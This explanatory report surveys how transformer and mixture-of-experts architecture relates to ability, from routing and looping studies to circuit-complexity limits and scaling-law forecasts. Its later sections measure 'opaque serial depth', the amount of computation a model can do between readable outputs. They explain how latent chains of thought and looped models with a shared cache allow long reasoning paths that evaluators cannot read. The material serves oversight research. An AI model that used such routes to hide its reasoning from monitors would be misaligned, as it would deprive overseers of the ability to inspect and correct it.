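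The same drop in loss did not always bring the same gain in ability. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted scores on language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge equally well at every level of sparsity. But sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect the sparser models did too little computation per token. In support of this, they found that writing out a chain of thought helped mixtures of experts more than it helped dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

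Nakamura and colleagues found a clearer divergence between trivia and mathematics scores. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 in use. As they added experts, training loss kept falling and scores on the trivia questions of TriviaQA kept rising, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell. Separate models trained mainly on Python code showed a similar pattern on programming tests. With few active parameters, sparser models did better on everything, but with more active parameters, the best models for mathematics and programming were denser.

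On the mathematics problems, performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a corpus of 125 billion tokens. Adding more experts spreads the same text more thinly, so each expert has less to learn from. A very large mixture of experts may still be good at mathematics if it is trained on enough text. If the ratio held at larger scales, a developer with 10 trillion tokens would not reach it until the model had 500 billion parameters. Nakamura and colleagues say that more data could make sparser models the better choice even for reasoning.

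Elicitation did not fully make up the loss when Nakamura and colleagues tested it. They had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. They also trained the models further on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. In another test, they made a model trained to use two experts per token use more at test time. This occasionally raised its score on a single attempt, but the original setting worked best when they sampled many answers. An evaluator therefore probably can't reveal much hidden skill by switching on more experts.

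These studies agree less about reasoning in general than their titles suggest. Jelassi and colleagues class HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, as a commonsense test, while Nakamura and colleagues use it to test memorization and find that scores keep improving with more experts. The contrast is best supported between recalling facts and solving mathematics or programming problems. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models with different numbers of experts solved different GSM8K problems, so averages can hide differences within one subject.

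### Changing the routes

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared five layouts for routing tokens among experts. All five choose experts by the angle between a token's vector and a learned vector for each expert. Some send the token to one group of experts, while others then send the updated vector to another group, up to three times within one layer. The researchers trained each layout three times, and all 15 models ended with perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72. A statistical test confirmed that the layouts were equivalent to within one point of perplexity.

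Even much cruder routing reduced performance only a little. A model that sent tokens to experts by a fixed, unlearned rule reached 36.04, though in a single run. A standard learned router did better than all five layouts, at 32.76, but had more than five times as many routing parameters. When the researchers gave one of their own routers the same number of parameters, the gap shrank by about two thirds.

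The repeated visits seem to have added little because each changed the token's vector in much the same direction as the one before. Ternovtsii and Bilak got the same performance from a single visit by multiplying its output by a learned number. The trained model was mostly making one step larger, although a diagram of the layer would have shown three successive steps.

These models had only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained for about 14 passes over a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Ternovtsii and Bilak also mainly compared the models' perplexity, not their separate abilities, and Jelassi and colleagues found that models with equal perplexity can differ in factual recall. The result is therefore good evidence that a more elaborate layout need not improve prediction, at least in small models, but weaker evidence that the layouts would give equal skills on every task.

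### Do experts specialize by subject?

In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Mixtral's developers report little sign that the model's sub-networks, called "experts", specialise in subjects such as biology or law. They coloured each token in samples of text according to the first expert the router chose for it. The choices seemed to follow syntax more than subject, especially in the first and last layers. If one expert handled biology, evaluators could inspect it for dangerous knowledge, or developers could delete it.

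The balancing penalty is one reason to expect this, because it pushes every expert towards the same share of tokens, and a rare subject would not supply enough to fill a share. However, Mixtral has only eight large experts per layer, so a model with 128 smaller ones could divide its work more finely. Mankash and colleagues cite research in which whole experts in some models corresponded to a recognizable meaning.

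Even when experts specialize, their contributions may be hard to separate. In a standard mixture of experts, each chosen expert returns a full-length vector and the layer adds these vectors, so several experts can change the same number in the output. Mankash and colleagues tested how easy the individual numbers were to interpret by having a language model describe what a number responded to in one set of passages, then checking the description on other passages. The standard mixture of experts scored 0.268, below the dense model's 0.375. A modified design, in which each expert could change only its own part of the output, scored 0.523 but predicted text less well than the standard one.

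Pruning experiments also suggest that useful skills are not neatly separated by expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compares two ways of shrinking GLM-4.7-Flash. One removes 16 of the 64 experts in a layer, and the other removes a quarter of the individual units within the experts. Across eleven tasks, the model averaged 69.0 per cent after losing whole experts and 71.9 per cent after losing individual units. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions did not have exactly equal memory or parameter budgets. Still, if the least useful experts had been nearly self-contained, removing them whole should have done less harm. For now, evaluators have no good reason to assume that removing an expert removes a model's ability in a particular subject.

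### Routing through more layers

A router can also control how much processing a token gets. *SMELT* (2026) describes a design called Mixture-of-Recursions, in which the router learns how many times to loop each token through a shared block of layers. Adding experts does roughly the reverse of looping, since it adds stored weights without changing the number of successive steps.

Looping might favour reasoning, just as extra experts favour memory. *SMELT* cites supporting work by Saunshi and colleagues, whose looped models predicted text less well than ordinary models with equal compute but did better on reasoning tasks than expected from their perplexity. However, the looped models also had fewer stored parameters, so the comparison could not separate the effect of looping from the effect of storing less.

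Another study it cites, by Schwethelm and colleagues, estimated how much performance dense models lose by reusing weights. Running a block *r* times was about equivalent to having *r*^0.46 different blocks, so two passes were equivalent to about 1.4 blocks and four passes to about 1.9. For the same amount of computation, separate blocks gave better predictions.

Mixtures of experts make a fairer test possible because researchers can adjust stored parameters and computation separately. *SMELT* matched looped and ordinary models on computation per token, total parameters and the memory that attention needs for earlier tokens. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs its middle 6 layers twice, which makes 18 layers of computation. Its vectors are shortened to 1,056 numbers to offset the extra computation, and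 it has 288 experts per layer to restore the total number of parameters. The final models differed by 2.9 per cent in computation and 0.4 per cent in parameters.

The researchers trained models of up to 54 billion parameters in this way, and the looped ones had lower loss at every scale and level of sparsity. They estimate that looping saved 7 to 10 per cent of training compute at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, and 15 to 18 per cent at ten times that budget. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the looped model scored higher in 29 of the 30 comparisons in which the ordinary model scored well above chance. Benchmark scores improved more than expected from the drop in loss.

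But the looped models were also deeper and narrower, had more experts, and added only half of each looped layer's output to the token's vector. In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a control with the same 18 layers of computation but separate weights for every layer. The looped model had 6 middle layers with 88 experts each and ran them twice, so the control had 12 middle layers with 44 experts each to keep the total number of experts the same. The researchers then introduced the changes in stages and trained the models with two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights. The table shows the change in loss at each stage, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. One unit is about 0.1 per cent of the ordinary model's loss, and negative numbers are improvements.

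| Change to the ordinary model | With AdamW | With Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper and narrower, with smaller experts | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| Experts rearranged, middle layers' output halved | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Middle layers looped | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Total | −6.3 | −3.2 |

Looping itself made no difference that the researchers could distinguish from chance. They also proved that halving the output amounts to training those layers with different optimizer settings, including a lower learning rate, so it does not change what the network can represent. Changing the optimizer from AdamW to Muon in the ordinary model reduced the loss by 23.6 units, almost four times the reduction from the entire looped design with AdamW.

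Tian and colleagues also tested looping as a use of extra compute. Running the ordinary model's middle layers a second time reduced its loss by 11.5 units. A deeper model with the same computation and total parameters, but separate layers, reduced loss by 10.4 units, or about 90 per cent as much. A mixture of experts can therefore get most of looping's benefit by having more layers with fewer experts in each.

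This does not settle what happens in large models. The main experiments used 1.3 billion stored parameters, the largest used 3 billion, and all the runs with a separate-layer control used less compute than the smallest budget for which *SMELT* gives a saving. Tian and colleagues also compared models only by loss, so they could have missed an effect on particular abilities. The two studies also got opposite results for ordinary models. An 18-layer mixture of experts did worse than a 12-layer one in *SMELT* but better in Tian and colleagues' experiments, and Tian and colleagues do not know why. They also note that the developers of GLM-5.4 report gains from looping part of a model they had already trained, using about 10 per cent more training compute. Those developers also say that looped models trained from scratch still do worse than ordinary ones at equal compute.

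### What a total parameter count leaves out

The best-supported effect of routing is a shift towards factual recall. Adding experts while keeping the computation per token the same usually gives a model more factual knowledge. Its mathematics and programming may improve too, but they depend more on active parameters and on the amount of training text per parameter. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, both eventually got worse. The total parameter count is therefore a better guide to how much a model might have memorized than to how well it will solve an unfamiliar problem.

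A model's total parameter count may be a poor guide to how much computation it does per token. Pruning a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash's experts reduces the total considerably, but the router still picks four experts of the same width for each token, so the number of active parameters stays the same.

Knowing a model's active parameter count as well as its total is useful, but the two counts are not enough to rank models from different developers reliably. Mixtral has fewer total parameters than Meta's dense model Llama 2 70B and less than a fifth as many active ones, yet its developers reported that it performed better. Differences in data and training between released models can easily outweigh the effect of routing.

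The number of active parameters also reflects only the computation for one token, and a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If we estimate total computation as active parameters multiplied by tokens, a model with 13 billion active parameters that writes 1,000 tokens does almost three times as much computation as a dense model with 47 billion parameters that writes 100. An evaluator comparing the two on hard problems needs to know how much each can write. The number of layers matters too, because extra experts give a model more sub-networks to route among at each layer but don't increase the number of successive steps it can take before it produces a token.

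## What can be proved about a model from its architecture alone?

Computer scientists have turned the limit that layers place on successive steps into theorems about every transformer, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

Each layer computes the vector at a position only from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier positions. In a model with 28 layers, information can therefore go through at most 28 rounds of processing in one forward pass. A longer prompt increases the total computation but not the number of rounds, because each layer processes all positions in parallel.

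### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a model must work out their final order from a list of swaps. Swapping places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5 changes the row from ABCDE to BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB. The same three swaps in reverse order give CEBDA. Because the order of the swaps matters, the model can't find the final row by counting how often each swap occurs. Tracking a light switch is easier, since the number of flips determines whether a light that starts off ends up on.

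Applying the swaps one at a time takes 64 dependent steps for a list of 64 swaps. A faster method is possible because two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement. A network can combine 64 swaps into 32 rearrangements in parallel, then combine those into 16, and so on, finishing in 6 rounds. But this method needs another round each time the list doubles in length, while the network's number of layers stays the same. Unless there is a faster method that nobody has found, any fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough list.

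### The theorem and its assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this exact by comparing transformers with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates that work on 0s and 1s. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the most gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, on its way to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates in these circuits can check whether at least, or at most, *k* of their inputs are 1.

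The theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers that store each number in O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. A TC⁰ circuit can compute anything such a transformer computes in one forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

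The five-object puzzle belongs to NC¹, a class of problems for which circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does when a network combines swaps in pairs. David Barrington's 1989 work implies that the puzzle is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The standard conjecture is that they differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim that transformers cannot solve the puzzle in one pass therefore depends on that conjecture.

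Merrill and Sabharwal also list harder problems, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, that are out of reach if TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This is a safer assumption than TC⁰ differing from NC¹, because P contains all of NC¹. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, it must also differ from P, but the reverse doesn't follow.

If a transformer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input, each forward pass falls within AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰, with gates that can't count. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Real models do use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, but that may be enough to count over inputs of ordinary length, so the theorem about TC⁰ is usually more useful.

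Merrill and Sabharwal's result concerns perfect solutions, and a model that failed on one list of swaps in a billion would satisfy it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved something stronger. They use a version of the puzzle with 60 possible arrangements, in which each instruction is a rearrangement that an even number of swaps could produce. Under a slightly stronger form of the same conjecture, the accuracy of any constant-depth procedure on random lists is at most

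1/60 + *n*^(−*k*)

for every constant *k*, once the list length *n* is large enough. On long lists, then, a single pass does no better than guessing. Adding meaningless filler tokens to the prompt doesn't help, and neither does looping the model a fixed number of times, because the depth still doesn't grow with the list.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes this limit. A model can write the arrangement after each swap (BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB), so each pass needs only the last arrangement and the next swap.

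Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from *t*(*n*) written tokens on an input of length *n*:

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) tokens. TIME and SPACE refer to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The left side means that a transformer can solve any problem with *t*(*n*) tokens that the machine can solve in *t*(*n*) steps. Each token records the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. On the next pass, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's place on the tape, then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. The right side means that a transformer cannot solve problems that require more tape than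 *t*(*n*) + log *n*, up to a constant factor.

| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory, of order log *n* |
| About *n* | Any task of tracking a finite set of states, including the five objects |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

For a list of 1,000 swaps, log *n* is about 10 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a specific problem on which so few would help. With unlimited tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. The proofs of these gains assume an idealized form of attention and small changes to the standard design, while the upper limits apply with or without those changes. For models with fixed precision, *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps replace the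 layers that a serial problem would otherwise require.

A power of *n* can be very large. If a problem needs *n*² tokens and the input has 10,000 tokens, the model would have to run 100 million passes.

### What trained models manage

He et al. trained small transformers on the 60-arrangement puzzle. Models that wrote out every intermediate arrangement got every test list right, up to the maximum length of 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9 per cent, about the same as guessing.

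They also trained models to answer without written steps. Models with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The limit is therefore real, but a large model may reach it only after many rearrangements. Each doubling of the layers almost quadrupled the number a model could follow, and if that trend continued, a model with 64 layers could follow several thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply only to "large enough" inputs, and a user may never write a prompt that long.

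Trained models can also fall well short of what their architecture allows. He and colleagues tried another puzzle with 60 possible arrangements, one that constant-depth circuits can solve at any length. Without written steps, their models got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128 moves. They also trained models to write down only some of the intermediate arrangements, so that each pass had to combine several moves. These models never did better than chance, although the theorem doesn't rule out combining two or three moves in a pass.

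The gap is wider in general-purpose models. He and colleagues described the puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. With its full chain of thought, it solved 62 per cent of problems with 4 moves and 29 per cent of those with 8. Without a chain of thought, it solved at most 3 per cent. It did as badly on puzzles for which the theorem sets no limit, and even the two-layer models could follow 8 moves. So the theorem can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed to follow 4 moves in one pass. More likely, its training never taught it to do this without writing out the steps.

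The theorem also can't rank models, because constant depth covers both 10 layers and 10,000 layers. A model that loops twice has the same theoretical limit as one that doesn't loop.

### Counting steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed an exact definition of opaque serial depth, a measure that does distinguish such models. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, first define the depth of a function *f*:

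Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

The gates work on ordinary numbers instead of 0s and 1s. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function such as the exponential to a single number. The circuit's size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's number of parameters. Without this limit, a shallow circuit could compute any function by using a giant lookup table like Block's.

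The evaluator marks some points in the computation as readable, usually the prompt and every token the model outputs. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points.

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes it gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Splitting the network's larger operations into gates produces such a circuit. The algorithm works backwards from a readable output until it reaches another readable point, adding each operation's depth to the largest total among its inputs. Adding *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because gates can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

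Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds them in two rounds (2 steps) and applies the activation function (1 step), for a total of 4.
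- The output unit multiplies four values (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

They did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. The program misses some shortcuts, so its figures are about 28 per cent higher.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
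|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. The bound mostly follows the number of layers, at around 180 steps per layer. For one block, the calculation by hand gives

45 + 7 log₂ *D* + 2 log₂ *H* + log₂ *F* + 2 log₂ *T*

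with each logarithm rounded up. *D* is the length of a token's vector, *H* is the length of the shorter vectors that attention compares, *F* is the number of units in the feed-forward network, and *T* is the number of tokens that attention covers. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 blocks cover only the latest 512 tokens. Each of these has a depth of 45 + 77 + 16 + 13 + 18 = 169. The other four cover the whole input of up to 32,768 tokens and have a depth of 181 each. The input and output stages add 48, which brings the total to 4,490.

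Opaque serial depth measures the length of a computation but not how much each step achieves. Of the 169 steps in a block, 68 come from four normalizations, which rescale the vector to keep its numbers in a suitable range. These probably don't account for two fifths of the block's reasoning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows in other designs. The table leaves out constant factors and uses *L* for the number of layers.

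| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought with *N* steps | *N* · *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Unreadable memory kept between uses | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. If nobody can interpret those vectors, 1,000 steps make the computation about 1,000 times as deep. In a recurrent network with 50 layers and a text of 100,000 tokens, the longest path can go up through 50 layers and along 100,000 tokens. These differences are much larger than any among the Gemma models, so this measure of depth is better at separating kinds of architecture than at ranking similar models.

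### Does routing make a model shallower?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active. The result was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that does a similar amount of computation per token. They took this as evidence that routing probably lowers serial depth.

But the two models differ in more than routing. The mixture of experts has 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and an input of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, vectors of 3,840 numbers and an input of 128,000 tokens.

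The formula for Gemma's blocks gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference in depth comes from the models' dimensions. A dense model built like Gemma but with the mixture's dimensions would have *D* = 2,048, *H* = 128 and *T* = 512. If *F* is 8,192, or four times *D*, each block has a depth of 167, and 28 blocks plus the input and output stages have a total depth of 4,724. The program would probably give about 6,000, since it tends to overshoot the formula by 28 per cent. Changing the dimensions would therefore remove about 5,200 of the 7,172 steps that separate the two models, or nearly three quarters, without any routing.

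Other differences in design may explain much of the rest. Gemma normalizes its vectors before and after each main part of a block, and a plainer model may skip some of those steps. Routing adds a few steps, because the layer multiplies the outputs of eight experts by their weights (1 step) and adds them together (3 steps). Narrower experts remove few steps, since halving the width of a feed-forward network removes only one step from its final sum.

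So the comparison doesn't show that routing makes a network shallower. Any effect on depth is probably indirect, because a mixture of experts may have fewer layers than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. An evaluator who already knows the number of layers learns little more about depth from knowing that the model uses experts.

### Deciding what counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which points the evaluator marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest ways to judge this but give no firm rule. Readability is hard to judge in text diffusion models, which draft many tokens at once and then revise them. If every draft counts as readable, the depth is only that of a single revision. But if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

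Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a stricter rule. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They call their measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". A model's output counts as a readable point if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce such output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
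- The developer has not added other kinds of output, such as raw vectors or invented tokens with no human meaning.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

An evaluator can apply this rule before training, from the architecture and the training plan, but the rule misses some changes that matter. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and the NLS depth stays the same.

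Sheffield and colleagues also let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *d* is the length of a token's vector and *S* is the length of the input. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and up to 32,768 tokens of input. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 that they get from a detailed count.

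Both figures are less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. They are lower because the newer gates can do several operations at once and because, in the newer count, most of the normalization runs alongside other work. All three figures are valid upper bounds, but comparing two models makes sense only if the same method produced both numbers.

In this formula, doubling the vector length of Gemma 3 1B adds about 5 per cent to its depth, and doubling the input adds about 1 per cent. Only extra layers make a large difference. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models grows roughly with the fourth root of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many would be about twice as deep. None of the open models that reason in text had an NLS depth above 17,000. A model as shallow as Gemma 3 1B would reach almost 2 million if it took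 1,000 latent steps.

Some recurrent designs have a lower NLS depth. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally passes a hidden state from token to token, but its updates can also be combined in parallel, much as a network can combine swaps in pairs. Its depth then grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This lower figure applies even when a developer runs Mamba one token at a time, because NLS depth is a property of the function a network computes.

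### Long paths that do little

Two recent open models have much higher NLS depth than their number of layers suggests. One of them, Kimi K3, uses a recurrent form of attention that can run in parallel, like Mamba's updates, but with more overhead. Sheffield and colleagues think its extra depth is a modest reason for concern, though probably less of one than if the same depth came from more layers.

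Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek V4 Pro's high figure is misleading. Each of its 61 layers runs two repeated normalizations, and each normalization adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. Each one works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't contain any significant hidden reasoning. Without these normalizations, the longest path is 25 per cent shorter. The reduction is less than 12,200 steps, presumably because other work of similar length runs in parallel.

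An evaluator can correct for a case as clear as this one, but only by looking at what the steps do, which makes a simple number less appealing. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a better measure might give more weight to paths that involve more computation. That would help with steps that compute little, but not with the larger gap between what a path could compute and what the model has learned to compute along it.

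### When loops share a memory

A looped transformer that runs all its blocks *k* times for each token is *k* times as deep as one that runs them once. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online post about GPT-6 Astra, argues that such a model can do only a limited amount of sequential hidden reasoning. The hidden state doesn't build up over the whole text, and at some point extra loops on the same token presumably stop helping.

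This argument depends on how the model stores its past work. As a transformer processes each token, it saves vectors in the KV cache, which attention uses for later tokens. Each layer normally has its own part of the cache, so the first layer can use what the last layer computed for an earlier token only through the token that the model wrote.

Some looped designs save memory by letting several passes share the same part of the cache. Suppose a model makes 8 passes per token but has cache space for only 4. Pass 5 overwrites what pass 1 saved, pass 6 overwrites what pass 2 saved, and so on. When the model starts on the next token, its first pass uses the vectors that pass 5 saved for the previous token. The computation can continue from there to pass 5 and then move to the next token in the same way. Each token adds about 4 passes to the longest path, so a text of 1,000 tokens allows a path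 of about 4,000 passes that doesn't have to go through readable text.

Sheffield and colleagues agree that in a model with this kind of sharing, depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The tokens could even be filler. A developer who reports only the number of loops therefore hasn't established a limit on hidden reasoning over a long answer. An evaluator would also need to know which passes can use which parts of the cache.

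## How well does architecture predict test scores?

Researchers forecast a model's test scores by fitting formulas to the results of existing models, since the scores can't be predicted from the number of steps in its network. Model size and the amount of training text usually explain most of the differences between models, and finer details of design add little. But nearly all the models in these studies are ordinary transformers, so the studies are much weaker evidence about a new kind of architecture.

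### Where architecture enters a scaling law

A scaling law relates a model's loss to the resources its developers spend on training. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the most widely used version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimated the constants by training several hundred models and got E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens then has a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Doubling its parameters lowers the loss to about 2.51.

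The formula has no term for architecture, so a new design appears as a change in the constants. Lowering A reduces the number of parameters needed to reach a given loss by the same proportion at every size, whereas raising α gives a saving that grows with size.

Researchers often express such savings as effective compute, the amount of training compute the old design would need to match the new one. If a new design reaches any given loss with half the compute, its multiplier is 2, so training it with 10²¹ operations gives an effective compute of 2 × 10²¹ operations.

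A single multiplier works only if the fraction of compute saved doesn't depend on scale. Suppose the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−0.05) for an old design and C^(−0.06) for a new one, where C is training compute. If the two designs do equally well in a small experiment, the multiplier at that scale is 1. With 100,000 times as much compute, it would be 10.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) tested how much a transformer's shape matters when the number of parameters is about the same. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrower layers, and the paper concluded that performance depends strongly on scale and only weakly on shape. However, a 3 per cent difference is not trivial, because the paper's own formula has loss falling in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters,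 so a developer would need almost 50 per cent more parameters to reduce loss by 3 per cent.

Later work narrowed the claim. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay et al., 2021) found that a model's shape affected its performance on particular tasks after fine-tuning, even where it made little difference to pretraining loss. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another.

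*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain. They found much of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, at several scales. The transformers improved faster as compute grew, so their advantage widened. By extrapolating this trend and adding estimates from other research, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

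Many of the other innovations tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. A small experiment may therefore predict fairly well how a minor change to a transformer will perform at larger scales, but be less reliable for a design that replaces the transformer.

### Ninety-two open models

Evaluators usually care more about test scores than about loss. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected scores for 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All were dense transformers that had no further training after the main run. When the researchers fitted Kaplan's formula to each benchmark separately, parameters and training tokens explained 85 per cent of the variation in scores on GSM8K, but only 29 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

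They then added other features of each model:

- **Architecture:** the number of layers and attention heads, the length of the vectors, and the types of attention, normalization and position encoding.
- **Training data:** the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works, academic papers and English text.
- **Sample texts:** measurements of 5,000 to 10,000 texts that each model wrote without a prompt, such as how often question words appeared. These help to fill gaps where developers have not published their training data.

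The prediction method, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. One tree might split the models by whether they have more than 7 billion parameters, and then by whether code makes up over a fifth of their training text. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The researchers fitted the trees to two thirds of the models, predicted the scores of the remaining third, and repeated this with each third held out in turn. They started with the numbers of parameters and training tokens as features, then repeatedly added whichever feature reduced the error most, until no feature helped by more than a tiny amount.

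The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the benchmarks. The first column of figures is for a forecaster who always guesses the median score.

| Benchmark | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | With added features | Reduction from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
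| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 10.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 9% |

Across all the benchmarks, the added features reduced the error by 3 to 28 per cent compared with scale alone. Scale still accounted for most of the total reduction. On MMLU, parameters and tokens reduced the error by 8.3 points, and everything else reduced it by another 0.4.

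The features that the procedure chose roughly indicate how the remaining gain divides between data and architecture. On GSM8K it chose only features of the training data and sample texts, so architecture beyond the parameter count contributed nothing to the 16 per cent reduction. On LAMBADA it chose the share of code in the training data and whether parts of each block run in parallel, so both data and architecture contributed. On MMLU with examples, the predictions relied more on architecture, including input length and the number of attention heads.

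Over the 13 test settings, the procedure made 49 choices beyond parameters and tokens: 20 about training data, 11 about sample texts and 18 about architecture. Four of the architecture choices were vector length or the number of attention heads, which usually grow with the model. This count is crude, since one choice can reduce the error much more than another, but it fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that design choices unrelated to scale had minor effects. The sample texts can't be used to forecast scores before training, because only a trained model can write them.

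Liu and colleagues followed up two of their findings about data with an experiment, but ran no such experiment on architecture. They trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and changed only the mixture of text. Raising the share of code from 10 to 25 per cent reduced the loss on HumanEval from 1.53 to 1.33, but slightly increased the loss on LAMBADA. A higher share of web text lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA a little, which was consistent with their regression.

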